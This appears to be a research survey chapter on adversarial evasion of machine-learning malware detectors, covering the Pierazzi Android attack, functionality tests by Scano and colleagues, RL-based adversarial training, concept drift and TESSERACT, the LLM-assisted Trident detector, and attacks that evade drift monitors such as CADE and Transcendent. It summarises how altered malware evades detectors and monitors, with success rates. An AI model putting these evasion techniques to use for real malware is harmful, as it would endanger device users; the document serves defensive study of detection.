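To find out whether an altered attack still works, researchers have to change a real program and run it. They then need to measure how many altered programs the detector misses and how many of those still do what the original did. Most published experiments on Android malware have measured evasion much more thoroughly than function, and their success rates fall when broken programs are counted as failures.

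### The Android experiment of 2020

In 2020, Pierazzi and colleagues presented an attack on Android malware detectors as a test of their formal theory. They collected about 170,000 apps from 2017 and 2018 and labelled them with VirusTotal, a service that checks each uploaded file with about 70 antivirus engines. An app counted as harmless if no engine flagged it and as malicious if at least four did. They left out apps with one to three detections, so the results may not hold for borderline cases. About one app in ten was malicious.

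They trained the detectors on a random 66% of the apps and tested them on the other 34%. With a time-ordered split, they couldn't have separated the effect of the attack from the effect of concept drift.

One of the two detectors was DREBIN, a linear model. The other was Sec-SVM, a hardened version of DREBIN that caps the weight of every feature to spread the weights evenly, so that an attacker would have to change more features. The attacker had white-box access to both.

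The attack copied pieces of harmless apps into malicious ones without removing anything, and the added code never ran. In one setting, the attack stopped as soon as the detector's score fell below the threshold. In the high-confidence setting, it continued until the score was well inside the range of harmless apps.

The test set contained 5,952 malicious apps. Pierazzi and colleagues tried to disguise only those that the detector had flagged, 5,330 for DREBIN and 4,108 for the hardened version. In both settings and against both detectors, every altered app that the attack program could produce evaded detection. Altering an app usually took less than 100 seconds and never more than about 33 minutes.

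The 100% figure leaves out apps that caused an error in FlowDroid, the research tool that the attack used to analyse and edit apps. Pierazzi and colleagues excluded them because the errors came from fixable bugs in a prototype and had nothing to do with the detector. That is fair for judging whether the detector can recognise an altered app, but less fair for judging how often the attack, as they built it, would have produced an evasive app. The tool ran without error on 89.5% of the apps in the easier setting against DREBIN, but on only 73.3% in the high-confidence setting against the hardened detector. The share was probably lower there because the attack had to add more code, and each addition could cause an error.

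### Why the hardened detector did no better

The hardened detector forced the attack to change more features, but this made no difference to the outcome because the attacker didn't need to spend separate effort on each feature.

Suppose a malicious app scores +1.0. Against an ordinary detector, adding one feature with a weight of −1.2 is enough to hide it. If the hardened detector limits every weight to between −0.2 and +0.2, the attacker needs at least six features, which is six times as much work if they are added one at a time. But a component copied from a harmless app may bring a dozen features with it, and if enough of them have negative weights, copying that one component is still enough to hide the app.

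Later measurements by Scano and colleagues fit this explanation. In an idealised attack that sets features one by one, an average of 1.0 changed features was enough to evade DREBIN, and 6.2 were enough to evade the hardened version. With a repaired version of the 2020 copying attack, the averages were 20.7 and 26.6. Hardening therefore increased the number of changed features about sixfold in the idealised attack, but by less than a third in the copying attack.

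Most of those features were side effects. Before copying anything, the attack program estimated that it would change 5.0 features on average for DREBIN and 13.3 for the hardened detector. The rest came with code that the copied components depended on. These extra features could have raised the score again, as in the map screen example, but in this test every altered app still evaded the detector.

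Pierazzi and colleagues also compared the altered apps with harmless ones on several simple statistics. The vast majority fell within the normal range, and apps altered to evade DREBIN differed little from those altered to evade the hardened version. A defender who judged the hardening by feature counts would have expected the second group to differ much more from harmless apps than the first.

The hardening also made the detector worse at catching malware that had not been altered to evade it. DREBIN flagged 90% of the malicious test apps, while the hardened version flagged 69%. A malware author who changed nothing therefore had a 10% chance of getting past DREBIN and a 31% chance of getting past the hardened version. Pierazzi and colleagues attribute part of the loss to minor difficulties in training the hardened model, and a defender could recover some detections by lowering the threshold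 and accepting more false alarms. Still, the figures illustrate why Gilmer and colleagues wanted higher test error to count as lower security.

### Testing whether an altered app still does its job

Pierazzi and colleagues installed and started each altered app on an emulator, a program that imitates a phone. They called this a smoke test, which can reveal serious damage but can't cover everything an app does. For behavior the test didn't cover, they relied on the design of the attack. If the attack removes nothing and the code it adds never runs, the app should behave as before.

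Scano and colleagues reviewed ten earlier attacks on Android detectors in June 2026 and found that checks of this sort were typical. Some researchers confirmed only that the edited files could be reassembled into an app. Others installed or launched a few apps, often by hand. None compared what an app did before and after the attack in enough detail to show that its malicious behaviour had survived, and none published the code for their tests.

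An app can pass such a test after losing its malicious function, as the earlier example of the password stealer showed. The loss is easy to miss because malware often works in the background. The detector may well correctly label the damaged app harmless.

Scano and colleagues built a stricter test. They install the original app on a real phone, since some malware behaves differently when it detects an emulator. A program then works through the app's buttons and menus in a fixed order for four minutes. Meanwhile, other software records crashes and the app's calls to sensitive parts of the operating system, such as storage and networking. They then reset the phone and repeat the process with the altered app.

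The altered app has to meet three conditions. It must not crash, none of the code that the attack added as padding may run, and every monitored call that the original made must also occur in the altered version. If $C(z)$ is the set of monitored calls that app $z$ makes during its run, the last condition is

$$C(z) \subseteq C(\mathbf{T}(z))$$

This is a concrete example of the test suite $\Upsilon$ in the formal theory.

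An app could still pass without working properly, for example if it makes the right calls but sends the stolen passwords to the wrong address, or if the damaged part would only have run after five minutes. The test can also fail an app that works, because malware may behave differently from one run to the next, for example if a server doesn't answer, and the recording software sometimes misses calls. Running each original app twice and comparing the two runs would help estimate how often apps fail for reasons other than the attack.

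### How many altered apps still worked

Scano and colleagues applied the test to their own attack, DroidBreaker, and to three earlier ones. DroidBreaker makes small edits that add or disguise individual components. The earlier attacks were the 2020 attack, which copies whole components; ADE, another attack from 2020, which also makes small edits; and AdvDroidZero, a black-box attack from 2023 that copies components. The table shows how many altered apps passed each stage. The behaviour test is slow, so it covers only a sample of 50 apps per attack.

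| Attack | Installed | Ran without serious errors | Kept its observed behaviour |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Pierazzi and colleagues, as released | 4 of 4 | 0 of 4 | 0 of 4 |
| The same after one repair | 100 of 100 | 0 of 50 | 0 of 50 |
| The same after two repairs | 100 of 100 | 50 of 50 | 32 of 50 |
| ADE | 100 of 100 | 20 of 50 | 8 of 50 |
| AdvDroidZero | 66 of 100 | 42 of 50 | 28 of 50 |
| DroidBreaker, white-box | 100 of 100 | 50 of 50 | 46 of 50 |
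| DroidBreaker, black-box | 100 of 100 | 50 of 50 | 46 of 50 |

As released, the attack by Pierazzi and colleagues produced only four apps from 100 pieces of malware when aimed at DREBIN, and none when aimed at the hardened detector. After one repair, it produced an app from each of the 100. All of them installed, but none of the 50 sampled could run. A test that checked only installation would have counted all 100 as successes.

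The second repair got every app running, but many still behaved differently from the original. The number that kept their behaviour is 32 in the paper's table but 38 in its text. Scano and colleagues suggest that the code guarding the added components affects how the app runs and prevents some calls. If so, the argument from design was too optimistic, because code that never runs can still affect the code around it.

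Some of the 2020 attack's failures in the re-test may come from changes in Android and its tools since then. Pierazzi and colleagues reported that their altered apps installed and started on an emulator, while the re-test used a phone with Android 11. Scano and colleagues found that the attack's stability depended heavily on which versions of several tools they combined, and they got it working only after writing to its designers. An attacker would face the same changes and would have to keep the attack program up to date.

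ADE did worst. It produced no apps from the malware in the re-test, so Scano and colleagues tested 50 apps that ADE's designers had published. All 50 installed, but 30 crashed and only eight kept their behaviour.

Scano and colleagues designed both the test and the attack that does best on it, so a replication by another group would be valuable. The test can also go wrong, as their explanation of DroidBreaker's four failures shows. Two of the apps broke even when the researchers took them apart and reassembled them by hand without changing anything. For the other two, the recording software couldn't reconstruct the calls. These are sensible reasons not to blame the attack, but similar problems may have caused some of the competing attacks' failures.

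The size of the changes offers some independent support for the result, since an attack that makes more changes has more opportunities to break something. The repaired 2020 attack altered an average of 913.5 components per app and made the app about 24% larger. In the same white-box setting, DroidBreaker altered 8.6 components and increased the app's size by 0.17%.

### Counting broken apps as failures

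These results allow a rough correction of the reported success rates. For the 2020 experiment, the correction counts apps that caused tool errors as failures and assumes that 64% of the remaining apps kept their behaviour, as 32 of 50 did in the re-test. The re-test covered only the setting in which the attack stops at the threshold, so the last column omits the other setting.

| Detector and setting | Reported success | Tool errors count as failures | Changed behaviour counts too |
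|---|---:|---:|---:|
| DREBIN, stops at threshold | 100% | 89.5% | 57% |
| DREBIN, high-confidence | 100% | 85.0% | – |
| Hardened, stops at threshold | 100% | 80.4% | 51% |
| Hardened, high-confidence | 100% | 73.3% | – |

If 38 of 50 is the right number, the last column becomes 68% and 61%. Either way, the calculation gives only a rough estimate of the size of the correction, because it combines two experiments that used different apps, devices and versions of the attack program.

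Scano and colleagues made the correction themselves for black-box attacks. They attacked 100 malicious apps per detector and dataset, using at most 40 queries per app, and multiplied each success rate by the share of apps that had kept their behaviour. The table gives the results for DREBIN and for APIGraph, a detector that takes the meaning of system functions into account, with the corrected rates in brackets.

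| Detector | Date of test apps | DroidBreaker | AdvDroidZero |
|---|---|---:|---:|
| DREBIN | 2018 | 94% (86%) | 84% (48%) |
| APIGraph | 2018 | 95% (87%) | 70% (40%) |
| DREBIN | 2020–2022 | 96% (88%) | 31% (18%) |
| APIGraph | 2020–2022 | 85% (78%) | 30% (17%) |

DroidBreaker reached an average success rate of 96% (before correction) on the 2018 apps within ten queries per app. The rate-limited service in the earlier example allows 100 queries per account per day, so one account could attack ten apps a day. Retraining the detector every week would do little to interrupt such a short attack.

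The correction for AdvDroidZero is less certain than the table suggests. Multiplying the two rates assumes that broken apps evade the detector exactly as often as working ones. If a share $E$ of the altered apps evades the detector and a share $W$ still works, the share that does both can lie anywhere between

$$\max(0,\ E + W - 1) \quad \text{and} \quad \min(E, W)$$

For AdvDroidZero against DREBIN on the 2018 apps, $E$ is 84% and $W$ is 56%, so the true rate is between 40% and 56%. It may be towards the upper end if the apps that needed the most edits were more likely both to break and to remain detectable. The same calculation for DroidBreaker gives a much narrower range, 86% to 92%, because nearly all of its apps worked.

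The sample of 50 is also small, so with 28 successes the underlying rate could plausibly be anything from 42% to 69%. And if Scano and colleagues drew those 50 apps only from the 66 in 100 that installed, the 84% must also be reduced to account for the failures at installation, which would bring it down to about 31%. An experiment could avoid these problems by running the behaviour test on every app that evades the detector and reporting a single number, the share of the original malware that became both evasive and functional.

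The difference between a 57% and a 100% chance of success matters a great deal to an attacker who needs to disguise one particular program, but less to a criminal with thousands of programs, who can test the altered versions and throw away the broken ones. Even at 57%, the 2020 attack would have turned the 5,330 apps that DREBIN flagged into about 3,000 working ones that it missed. Criminals can also test their programs more easily than researchers can. For example, the author of a password stealer only has to check whether passwords arrive.

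The correction is more important for comparing attacks and defences. A defence might appear to reduce evasion from 84% to 50% even if most of the apps it blocked didn't work. A detector trained on broken apps learns to recognise programs that nobody would send.

### Commercial scanners

Research detectors such as DREBIN are convenient targets because their code is public, but few people rely on them for protection. Scano and colleagues therefore also tried DroidBreaker against the commercial engines on VirusTotal. They used 100 malicious apps and allowed ten submissions for each. The only feedback available to the attack was the number of engines that flagged the app.

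On average, 27% of the engines flagged an original app and 13% flagged the altered version. Scano and colleagues also submitted the apps with a new digital signature and no other change, which alters the file's fingerprint but not its code. This reduced detections to 22%, so the new signature accounts for about a third of the drop and the changes to the app's components account for the rest.

The effect of a new signature varied between malware families. For the Joker family, the average number of engines detecting the samples fell from 23 to 14 with a new signature and to 8 with the full attack. For zdtad, a new signature made almost no difference (22 to 21), while the full attack reduced the number to 15. Some engines evidently recognise particular files, while others analyse the contents.

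After the attack, 6 to 15 engines still flagged the average app, depending on the family. A company that checked every file with all 70 engines would still have a strong warning, but a person who relies on one antivirus product is more likely to be unprotected than before.

Detection counts like these also determine the labels in much of the research on Android malware, including the two datasets that Scano and colleagues used. One dataset labels an app as malicious if more than four engines flag it, and the other if more than ten do. The average altered app from each of the six families would still be labeled malware under the lower threshold, but in four of the families it would not be under the higher one, and so would no longer enter a training set as an example of malware.

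The experiment doesn't measure how well the engines' makers protect their customers. VirusTotal's engines scan an uploaded file, but a security product on a phone may also monitor what an app does when it runs, or block the site it came from. The experiment also doesn't distinguish engines that use machine learning from those that don't, so the drop in detections doesn't measure how vulnerable learned models are.

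### Training on attacks that a program could carry out

If attackers can make only certain changes to a program, a defender can train the detector on programs changed in those ways. Tsingenopoulos, Cortellazzi and colleagues (2024) tried this in *How to Train your Antivirus*, using a model that an industrial partner runs as one component of a widely known commercial antivirus for Windows.

The model's input is a report from a sandbox, not a program's code. A sandbox is an isolated computer on which the defender runs a suspicious program and records what it does. The report lists the program's actions in 13 categories, such as the files it opened, the system settings it changed and the commands it executed. Reports average about 1,000 entries.

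Tsingenopoulos and colleagues first listed the ways an attacker could change such a report without breaking the program. The attacker can add entries in every category, because a program can always do something extra. The attacker can also replace most names, since malware that writes a file called "a.exe" would work just as well with "b.exe", provided the name changes everywhere. They ruled out replacing calls to the operating system, because it could break the program, and removing entries, because it would generally require rewriting the source code.

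Tsingenopoulos and colleagues then trained an attacker by reinforcement learning, in which a program called an agent tries actions and learns from rewards. The agent makes one permitted change to a report at a time and receives a reward when the detector becomes less confident that the report comes from malware. The researchers collected the altered reports, retrained the detector on them together with the original ones, and trained a new agent against the result. They repeated this 15 times. They started each agent from scratch because agents from earlier rounds often failed against the retrained detector, while new ones still found ways to evade it.

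For comparison, they hardened another copy of the model with gradient-based training, the standard method for images. The table shows how often a newly trained agent succeeded against each version on reports that neither the model nor the agent had seen. In the lower half, the model has to tell malware families apart, so the agent succeeds when the model names the wrong family.

| Task and training | Success with up to 1,000 changes | Success with up to 2,000 changes | Accuracy without attack |
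|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Malware or harmless: ordinary | 73.8% | 80.2% | 99.0% |
| Malware or harmless: gradient-based | 72.2% | 71.8% | 99.1% |
| Malware or harmless: permitted changes | 0.0% | 1.6% | 99.1% |
| Malware family: ordinary | 100% | 99.8% | 98.8% |
| Malware family: gradient-based | 99.5% | 99.8% | 98.8% |
| Malware family: permitted changes | 0.0% | 0.5% | 98.8% |

The limits were generous, since 1,000 changes is enough to rewrite or double an average report. The ordinary model often failed after as few as ten changes. Gradient-based training barely helped, probably because it taught the model to resist changes that don't correspond to any real report. Dyrmishi and colleagues similarly found that training on unrealistic examples did almost nothing to make a malware detector more robust.

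Training the malware classifier on permitted changes almost eliminated successful attacks without reducing accuracy. The explanations produced with its classifications suggest that retraining worked by changing which features the model relied on. At first, it relied heavily on file names, which an attacker can change at will. After retraining, it relied less on files and more on system settings and on operating system calls, which are the only category in which the attacker can't replace anything.

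### What the hardening covers

Tsingenopoulos and colleagues also offer a theoretical guarantee. They call a model $p$-robust if it resists an attacker with a given list of permitted changes with probability $p$. If the agent receives a reward $R$ of 1 for evading the model and 0 otherwise, and $\pi^*$ is the best possible strategy, then

$$\mathbb{E}_{\pi^*}[R] = P(\text{evasion}) = 1 - p$$

This follows from the definitions, but nobody knows the best strategy, $\pi^*$. A trained agent's strategy may not be close to it, so the agent's success rate is a lower limit on what an ideal attacker would achieve. If an agent never succeeds, that is good evidence of robustness, especially when several agents trained from scratch all fail, but it doesn't prove that $p$ is 1.

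Training a new agent for the final test makes this evaluation stricter than one that reuses an old attack. However, the test still uses the same list of permitted changes as the training did, a limitation similar to one in the experiment by Jurečková and colleagues.

The experiment altered reports rather than programs. Building and running a new program for every change would have taken about seven years on the equipment that Tsingenopoulos and colleagues had, while editing the reports took about 45 hours. They argue that defenders have an advantage because an attacker has to produce a working program, while a defender only needs to know what its report would look like. To check that the edits were realistic, they modified the sandbox's monitoring software to make the same substitutions while malware was running, and confirmed by hand on a few programs that the malware still worked. Scano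 and colleagues collected far more evidence for Android that altered programs still worked. However, a defender can tolerate more mistakes, for the same reason that feature rules do less harm when they are too broad than too narrow.

The data were also less varied than what the antivirus would encounter in use. All 17,600 malicious programs came from three families. Tsingenopoulos and colleagues chose these families because they misbehave even without an internet connection, and safety rules kept the sandbox offline. The 8,600 harmless programs came from a public collection of software packages. Two thirds of the sample was malware, compared with a tenth in the Android experiment. Accuracy of 99% on such data doesn't show how many false alarms the hardened model would raise on the software that customers install, or how it would handle malware that receives commands from a server.

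Like Gimenez and colleagues, Tsingenopoulos and colleagues rule out changes to source code, although their threat model includes malware writers among the adversaries. A malware writer could redesign a program so that it no longer makes some of the calls the hardened model relies on. A defender who expects such attacks would have to extend the list of permitted changes and retrain the model.

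## Experiments that keep data in date order

The Android experiment of 2020 split its apps at random, which kept concept drift out of its results. But almost every program that a deployed detector classifies is newer than those it was trained on, so its accuracy can fall even if nobody targets it.

Malware changes because its writers add functions and rework their code to avoid detection, and because new families (groups of closely related programs) replace old ones. Harmless software changes too, for example when a new version of Android offers functions that older apps could not have called.

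### How a random split lets a detector learn from the future

Many malware studies use ten-fold cross-validation. The researcher divides the programs at random into ten groups, trains the detector on nine, tests it on the tenth, and repeats this until every group has been used once for testing.

Suppose a new family appears in November 2016 with 100 variants. Each training set will contain about 90 of them, so the detector only has to recognise the other ten by their resemblance to the 90. A real detector trained at the end of 2014 would have had none of the 100 in its training data.

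In *TESSERACT*, Pendlebury, Pierazzi and colleagues (2018) measured how much this matters, using 129,728 Android apps dated from January 2014 to December 2016 from the public archive AndroZoo. They tested two detectors, DREBIN and MaMaDroid. MaMaDroid models how the functions in an app call one another.

TESSERACT proposes three rules for testing a malware detector fairly. All training programs must be older than all test programs. Within each test period, malware and harmless programs must come from the same dates, because otherwise the detector may learn to tell old apps from new ones. Finally, the test data must contain a realistic share of malware. For Android, the paper uses 10%, since estimates ranged from 6% to 18.8%.

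The table gives F1 scores, which combine precision (the share of flagged apps that are malware) and recall (the share of malware that was flagged). In the date-ordered tests, the detectors were trained on apps from 2014 and tested on apps from 2015 and 2016.

| Malware in training and test data | Split | DREBIN | MaMaDroid |
|---|---|---:|---:|
| 10% | Random | 0.91 | 0.83 |
| 10% | Date order | 0.58 | 0.32 |
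| 90% | Random | 0.98 | 0.97 |
| 90% | Date order | 0.94 | 0.96 |

With a realistic share of malware, testing in date order lowered DREBIN's F1 score by more than a third and MaMaDroid's by more than half. With 90% malware, the decline almost vanished, but even a program that flags every app would score well on such data. Its precision would be 0.9 and its recall 1, giving an F1 score of about 0.95, compared with 0.18 on data with 10% malware. A test can therefore keep its data in date order and still hide the effect of drift. The original MaMaDroid paper had reported F1 scores of up to 0.99, using cross-validation on data that were 86% malware.

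### A measure of performance over time

One score for two years doesn't show when a detector began to fail. Pendlebury and colleagues score it month by month and then combine the scores in a measure called area under time (AUT):

$$\mathrm{AUT} = \frac{\tfrac{1}{2}s_1 + s_2 + \dots + s_{N-1} + \tfrac{1}{2}s_N}{N-1}$$

Here $s_k$ is the score in month $k$ and $N$ is the number of months. Suppose a detector has F1 scores of 0.9, 0.7 and 0.5 in its first three months. Then

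$$\mathrm{AUT} = \frac{0.45 + 0.7 + 0.25}{2} = 0.7$$

A random split of the same apps might report 0.9, because the training data would include apps from all three months.

The formula gives the first and last months half the weight of the others. Scores of 0.9, 0.5 and 0.7 still average 0.7, but their AUT is 0.65. AUT also does not reflect the direction of change, so a detector that rises steadily from 0.5 to 0.9 has the same AUT, 0.7, as one that falls steadily from 0.9 to 0.5. AUT is convenient for comparing detectors, but it does not replace the monthly scores.

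Over the 24 test months, the AUT was 0.58 for DREBIN, 0.32 for MaMaDroid and 0.64 for DeepDrebin, a neural network that uses DREBIN's features. These results seemed to suggest that deep learning handles drift better, but Pendlebury and colleagues avoided claiming this in general.

*TESSERACT* (Kan, McFadden and colleagues, 2024), the extended version of the study, used 259,230 apps and followed the detectors for four years instead of two. DREBIN scored 0.85 in cross-validation and DeepDrebin scored 0.84, but their AUTs over 48 months were 0.50 and 0.49. The table breaks these down by year.

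| Test year | DREBIN | DeepDrebin |
|---|---:|---:|
| 2015 | 0.72 | 0.69 |
| 2016 | 0.51 | 0.55 |
| 2017 | 0.39 | 0.35 |
| 2018 | 0.39 | 0.37 |

DeepDrebin had an advantage only in the second year. The decline was also uneven. DREBIN's AUT fell from 0.55 in the third quarter of 2018 to 0.14 in the fourth, so a defender who checked the detector in September would have had little warning of the drop.

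These figures are for Android apps, and Kan and colleagues found less drift in Windows programs and PDF files. Both versions of the study, like the 2020 experiment, left out borderline apps, which only one to three antivirus engines had flagged.

### Retraining, labelling and rejection

A defender can respond to drift by retraining each month on all new programs, but someone has to label them first. Active learning reduces this work by having experts label only some of them, usually those the detector classifies with the least confidence. With rejection, the detector leaves low-confidence programs unclassified and quarantines them until a person can examine them.

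Pendlebury and colleagues compared these responses over the 24 test months. Where the number of quarantined apps differs, the table gives DREBIN's first.

| Response | Apps labelled | Apps quarantined | DREBIN AUT | MaMaDroid AUT |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| None | 0 | 0 | 0.577 | 0.317 |
| Rejection | 0 | 10,283 / 3,595 | 0.717 | 0.280 |
| Label 1% a month | 709 | 0 | 0.708 | 0.456 |
| Label 5% a month | 3,589 | 0 | 0.782 | 0.615 |
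| Label 25% a month | 17,989 | 0 | 0.821 | 0.674 |
| Label everything | 71,988 | 0 | 0.818 | 0.679 |

For DREBIN, labelling 1% of the apps produced over half the improvement that came from labelling all of them, and labelling 5% produced about 85% of it. Pendlebury and colleagues cite an estimate that an average company can label 80 programs a day. At that rate, labelling the 1%, or 709 apps, would take about nine days spread over two years. Labelling all the apps would take 900 days, longer than the experiment lasted.

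Rejection itself requires no extra labels, and it gave DREBIN about the same AUT as labelling 1% of the apps. But it left more than 10,000 apps in quarantine. Examining them at the same rate of 80 a day would take people about 129 days, while customers waited for apps that might be harmless.

Rejection can help only if a detector's wrong predictions tend to have low confidence. It made MaMaDroid's result worse, which suggests that many of MaMaDroid's mistakes had high confidence.

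Another option, which needs no new labels, is to remove some harmless apps from the training data, so that malware makes up a larger share and the detector flags more apps. When Pendlebury and colleagues raised malware's share from 10% to 50%, MaMaDroid's AUT rose from 0.317 to 0.527, but its false alarms rose from 274 to 4,160. In the four-year test, a similar adjustment raised DREBIN's AUT only from 0.50 to 0.51 and almost quadrupled its false alarms. A higher AUT may therefore not be worthwhile, depending on how much harm a false alarm does.

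The retraining results are probably optimistic because the detectors learned from labels that a real defender would not yet have had. Antivirus engines change their verdicts on apps, and Pendlebury and colleagues cite a finding that these verdicts take about a year to settle. They chose apps old enough to have settled labels, which is sensible for scoring a detector, but the retrained detectors also learned from those labels within a month or so of each app's appearance. A stricter test would train on the labels available at the time and use the settled ones only for scoring.

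### When to retrain

Retraining every month may be unnecessary if little has changed. *Concept Drift Detection and Adaptive Retraining of Malware Classification Models* (Berruz Chungata, Jureček and colleagues, 2026) compares models that are never retrained, models retrained on every new batch of 50 programs, and models retrained only after a monitor detects drift. The paper's new monitor finds the region of feature space that contains most of a batch, then counts how many programs in the next batch fall outside it. If the ratio of programs outside the region to programs inside it changes by more than a set amount, the model is retrained.

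All three monitors tested gave accuracy comparable to retraining on every batch, with substantially fewer retrainings, and the new monitor generally did best. The monitors detect drift without labels, but retraining still requires them.

However, the task was easier than malware detection, because each model had to tell one family of Android malware from another, with no harmless apps involved. The tests always used the 50 oldest samples of the comparison family, so later tests compared new programs from one family with old programs from the other. This breaks TESSERACT's rule about matching dates, and a model could have done well partly by recognising a program's age. Berruz Chungata and colleagues also tuned the models on the test data. They acknowledge this and describe the results as an upper bound.

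### A detector that needs less retraining

Features that change more slowly could reduce the need for updates. In *Trident* (May 2026), Saul, Chia and colleagues tried to derive such features from how programs behave when they run. They used BODMAS, a collection of Windows programs labelled with the date each first appeared, and downloaded sandbox reports for 50,090 malicious and 40,803 harmless programs. They trained on programs seen up to September 2019 and tested on those from the following months, up to September 2020.

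Earlier detectors struggled with such reports because they are long and irregular. Saul and colleagues gave them to a large language model, Google's Gemini 3 Pro. When they asked it directly whether a program was malicious, it detected 96.2% of the malware in a sample but also flagged 8.8% of the harmless programs. One had changed the computer's internet proxy settings, which the model treated as suspicious although some harmless programs do this too.

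Saul and colleagues therefore had the model turn what it had labelled suspicious into rules that a computer could check. It wrote 13,998 rules from 4,307 malicious programs. The researchers tested each rule on 7,006 harmless programs and discarded any that flagged even one of them or didn't work properly. The remaining 8,648 rules included many near-duplicates, which they grouped together.

Trident combines three verdicts by majority vote. The first comes from an ordinary classifier, a set of decision trees that examines the file without running it. The second comes from the rules, which label a program malicious if more than six groups match, harmless if none match, and uncertain otherwise. The third comes from the language model, which reads the sandbox report. Trident uses it only when the trees and the rules disagree. The table gives averages over the test months.

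| Detector | Malware detected | False alarms |
|---|---:|---:|
| Decision trees, never updated | 93.6% | 0.10% |
| Decision trees, updated monthly | 95.8% | 0.08% |
| Rules, with the language model for uncertain cases | 93.6% | 0.24% |
| Trident | 96.4% | 0.03% |

The averages do not show that the decision trees did better than the rules for the first eight months and then declined sharply. Over the year, their F1 score fell from 0.975 to 0.91, while Trident's ended where it began. More than half of these programs are malware, so the scores are not comparable with those from the Android tests.

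New families explain only part of the decline. In September 2020, the decision trees missed 27.0% of malware from families absent from the training data, compared with 15.3% from families in it. But only about 15% of that month's malware came from new families, so roughly three quarters of the missed programs belonged to known families. A year earlier, in the first month after training, the trees had missed only 3.6% of malware from known families. The rules missed 3.4% of malware from known families in September 2020, which supports the view that a family's behaviour changes more slowly than its files.

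Saul and colleagues present Trident as a cheaper alternative to monthly updates because it needs no new labels. On this dataset the saving in labels is small, and Trident's accuracy is a better argument for it. The updated decision trees learned from an extra 1% of each month's programs, about 66, which would take less than a day to label at 80 a day. Trident needs a sandbox report for every program, and a run can take five minutes or more. At five minutes each, the month's 6,600 or so programs would occupy a single sandbox for 23 days, although machine time is cheaper than expert time.

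Using a language model also makes the rule about training dates harder to satisfy. Gemini's training data includes text written up to January 2025, years after the test programs appeared, so it may contain information about them. To check this, Saul and colleagues collected malware first seen in 2026, generated rules from 4,307 samples and tested them on another 589. The rules detected 93.9%, almost the same as the 94.2% that the rules alone had detected on BODMAS. This is good evidence against memorised answers but weaker evidence about drift, because they describe no date order between the two groups of 2026 samples and had no new harmless programs to measure false alarms.

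They also didn't test Trident against an attacker who knows how it works. The malware that the rules missed typically had very short sandbox reports, because it had crashed or because it had detected the sandbox and done nothing. An attacker could exploit this by writing malware that does nothing suspicious in the sandbox. No rule would match, and the language model would have little evidence that the program is malicious. Those two verdicts could outvote the decision trees even when the trees are right.

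### Evading the detector and the drift monitor together

A defender who uses a monitor to decide when to retrain or which programs to examine gives attackers a second thing to evade. In *Adversarial Evasion in Non-Stationary Malware Detection* (April 2026), Acharya and Zhang asked whether malware could get past a classifier without noticeably changing the overall pattern of the classifier's scores.

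Acharya and Zhang trained a neural network on BODMAS and gave the attacker white-box access. The attack followed the gradient and could change each of 2,381 features by at most 0.0005 standard deviations. Some versions added a penalty for moving away from the original malware. They compared the network's scores on the original and altered malware using several measures of drift, including Jensen–Shannon divergence, which is 0 for identical distributions and increases as they become more different.

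| Attack | Jensen–Shannon divergence | Malware classified as harmless | Drift detected? |
|---|---:|---:|---|
| No penalty | 0.0212 | 3.10% | No |
| Penalty on changed proportions (KL) | 0.0197 | 3.09% | No |
| Penalty on distance | 0.0124 | 3.09% | No |
| Penalty on group difference (MMD, linear) | 0.1099 | 3.71% | Yes |

The distance penalty reduced the divergence by about 40%, but the attacker didn't need it at this budget, because the attack also went undetected without it.

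The attack itself achieved very little. The 3.1% includes any malware that the network would have missed without an attack, and the paper doesn't report how much that was. In another run, the attack with the distance penalty had ten times the budget, and only 2.61% of the malware passed as harmless. The network's ordinary mistakes may therefore account for most of the 3.1%.

Larger changes worked better but left more evidence. With a limit of 0.1 standard deviations, the attack without a penalty got 72.0% of the malware past the network. Acharya and Zhang measured drift in these runs with the population stability index:

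$$\mathrm{PSI} = \sum_b (c_b-r_b)\ln\frac{c_b}{r_b}$$

Here $r_b$ is the share of scores that fell in range $b$ before the attack, and $c_b$ is the share afterwards. The index rose to 0.511. Adding the distance penalty reduced it to 0.076, but then only 3.1% of the malware evaded detection.

The penalty on group difference had made the small attack easier to detect, but it was more useful here. With a limit of 0.2, the attack with the penalty got 94.9% of the malware through with a drift index of 0.333. It was more successful and caused less drift than the attack without a penalty at a limit of 0.1. Conclusions about stealth at one budget may therefore not hold at another.

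Such attacks may be harder to detect in practice than these figures suggest. The study compares altered malware with the original malware, whereas a defender sees a mixture of files and doesn't know which are malicious. Suppose a detector normally classifies 10% of files as malicious and 90% as harmless. If an attacker disguises a tenth of the malware, the shares become 9% and 91%. With only these two ranges, the index is about 0.0012, less than half the 0.0025 for the small attack without a penalty, which went undetected.

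The attack changed only feature vectors. Acharya and Zhang produced no working malware, and many of their vectors may not correspond to any real program. They also do not describe splitting the data by date. The study therefore shows how an attack on features can affect a drift measure, but not how a monitor would distinguish an attack from real drift.

### Evading monitors that examine individual programs

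Other monitors rank individual programs by how unfamiliar they look. Yang, Lie and Papernot (August 2026) attacked two of these, CADE and Transcendent, in *Empirical Analysis of Evasion and Poisoning Against Malware Data Drift Detection*. In their setting, a neural network classifies each program and an analyst examines the 500 most unfamiliar ones. The attacker succeeds only if the network classifies the malware as harmless and the analyst doesn't examine it.

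For Windows, the models learned from BODMAS programs up to September 2019, and the monitor ranked later programs, from November. For Android, the models learned from 2019 apps, and the monitor ranked apps from February 2020. The analyst's 500 programs made up about 8% of the Windows month and 12% of the Android month, far more than the 1% in the form of active learning above that used the fewest labels.

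The attacker knew a tenth of the training data and used it to build substitute models. The attacker could only increase feature values. For Windows, the attacker could change only 17 of the 2,381 features, because changing the others might break the program. For Android, Yang and colleagues assumed that an attacker could add any of the 16,978 features. The attacker computed one set of changes and applied it to all the malware.

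Larger changes worked better against the classifier alone. On the Windows data, success rose from 77.7% at the smallest limit to 100% at the two largest. With CADE added, making an already large change larger could reduce overall success, while large changes aimed at the classifier did better against Transcendent. The results differ because the two monitors define familiarity in different ways.

CADE uses an autoencoder, a neural network that compresses each program into a short list of numbers and learns to reconstruct the program from it. Training pulls programs with the same label together and pushes malware and harmless programs apart. CADE then compares a program's distance from the centre of each class with the typical distance for that class. The version of Transcendent tested here compares a program's distance from the boundary between the classes with the distances of the training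 programs.

In a simplified example, all the programs lie on a line, with the boundary at 0, malware on the left and the centre of the harmless programs at +10. If an attacker moves malware to +9, CADE classes it as familiar because it is close to typical harmless programs. If the attacker moves it to +30, the classifier's confidence that it is harmless is even higher, but CADE classes it as unfamiliar because it is 20 away from the centre. Transcendent rates +30 as a better example of a harmless program than +9 because it is further from the boundary.

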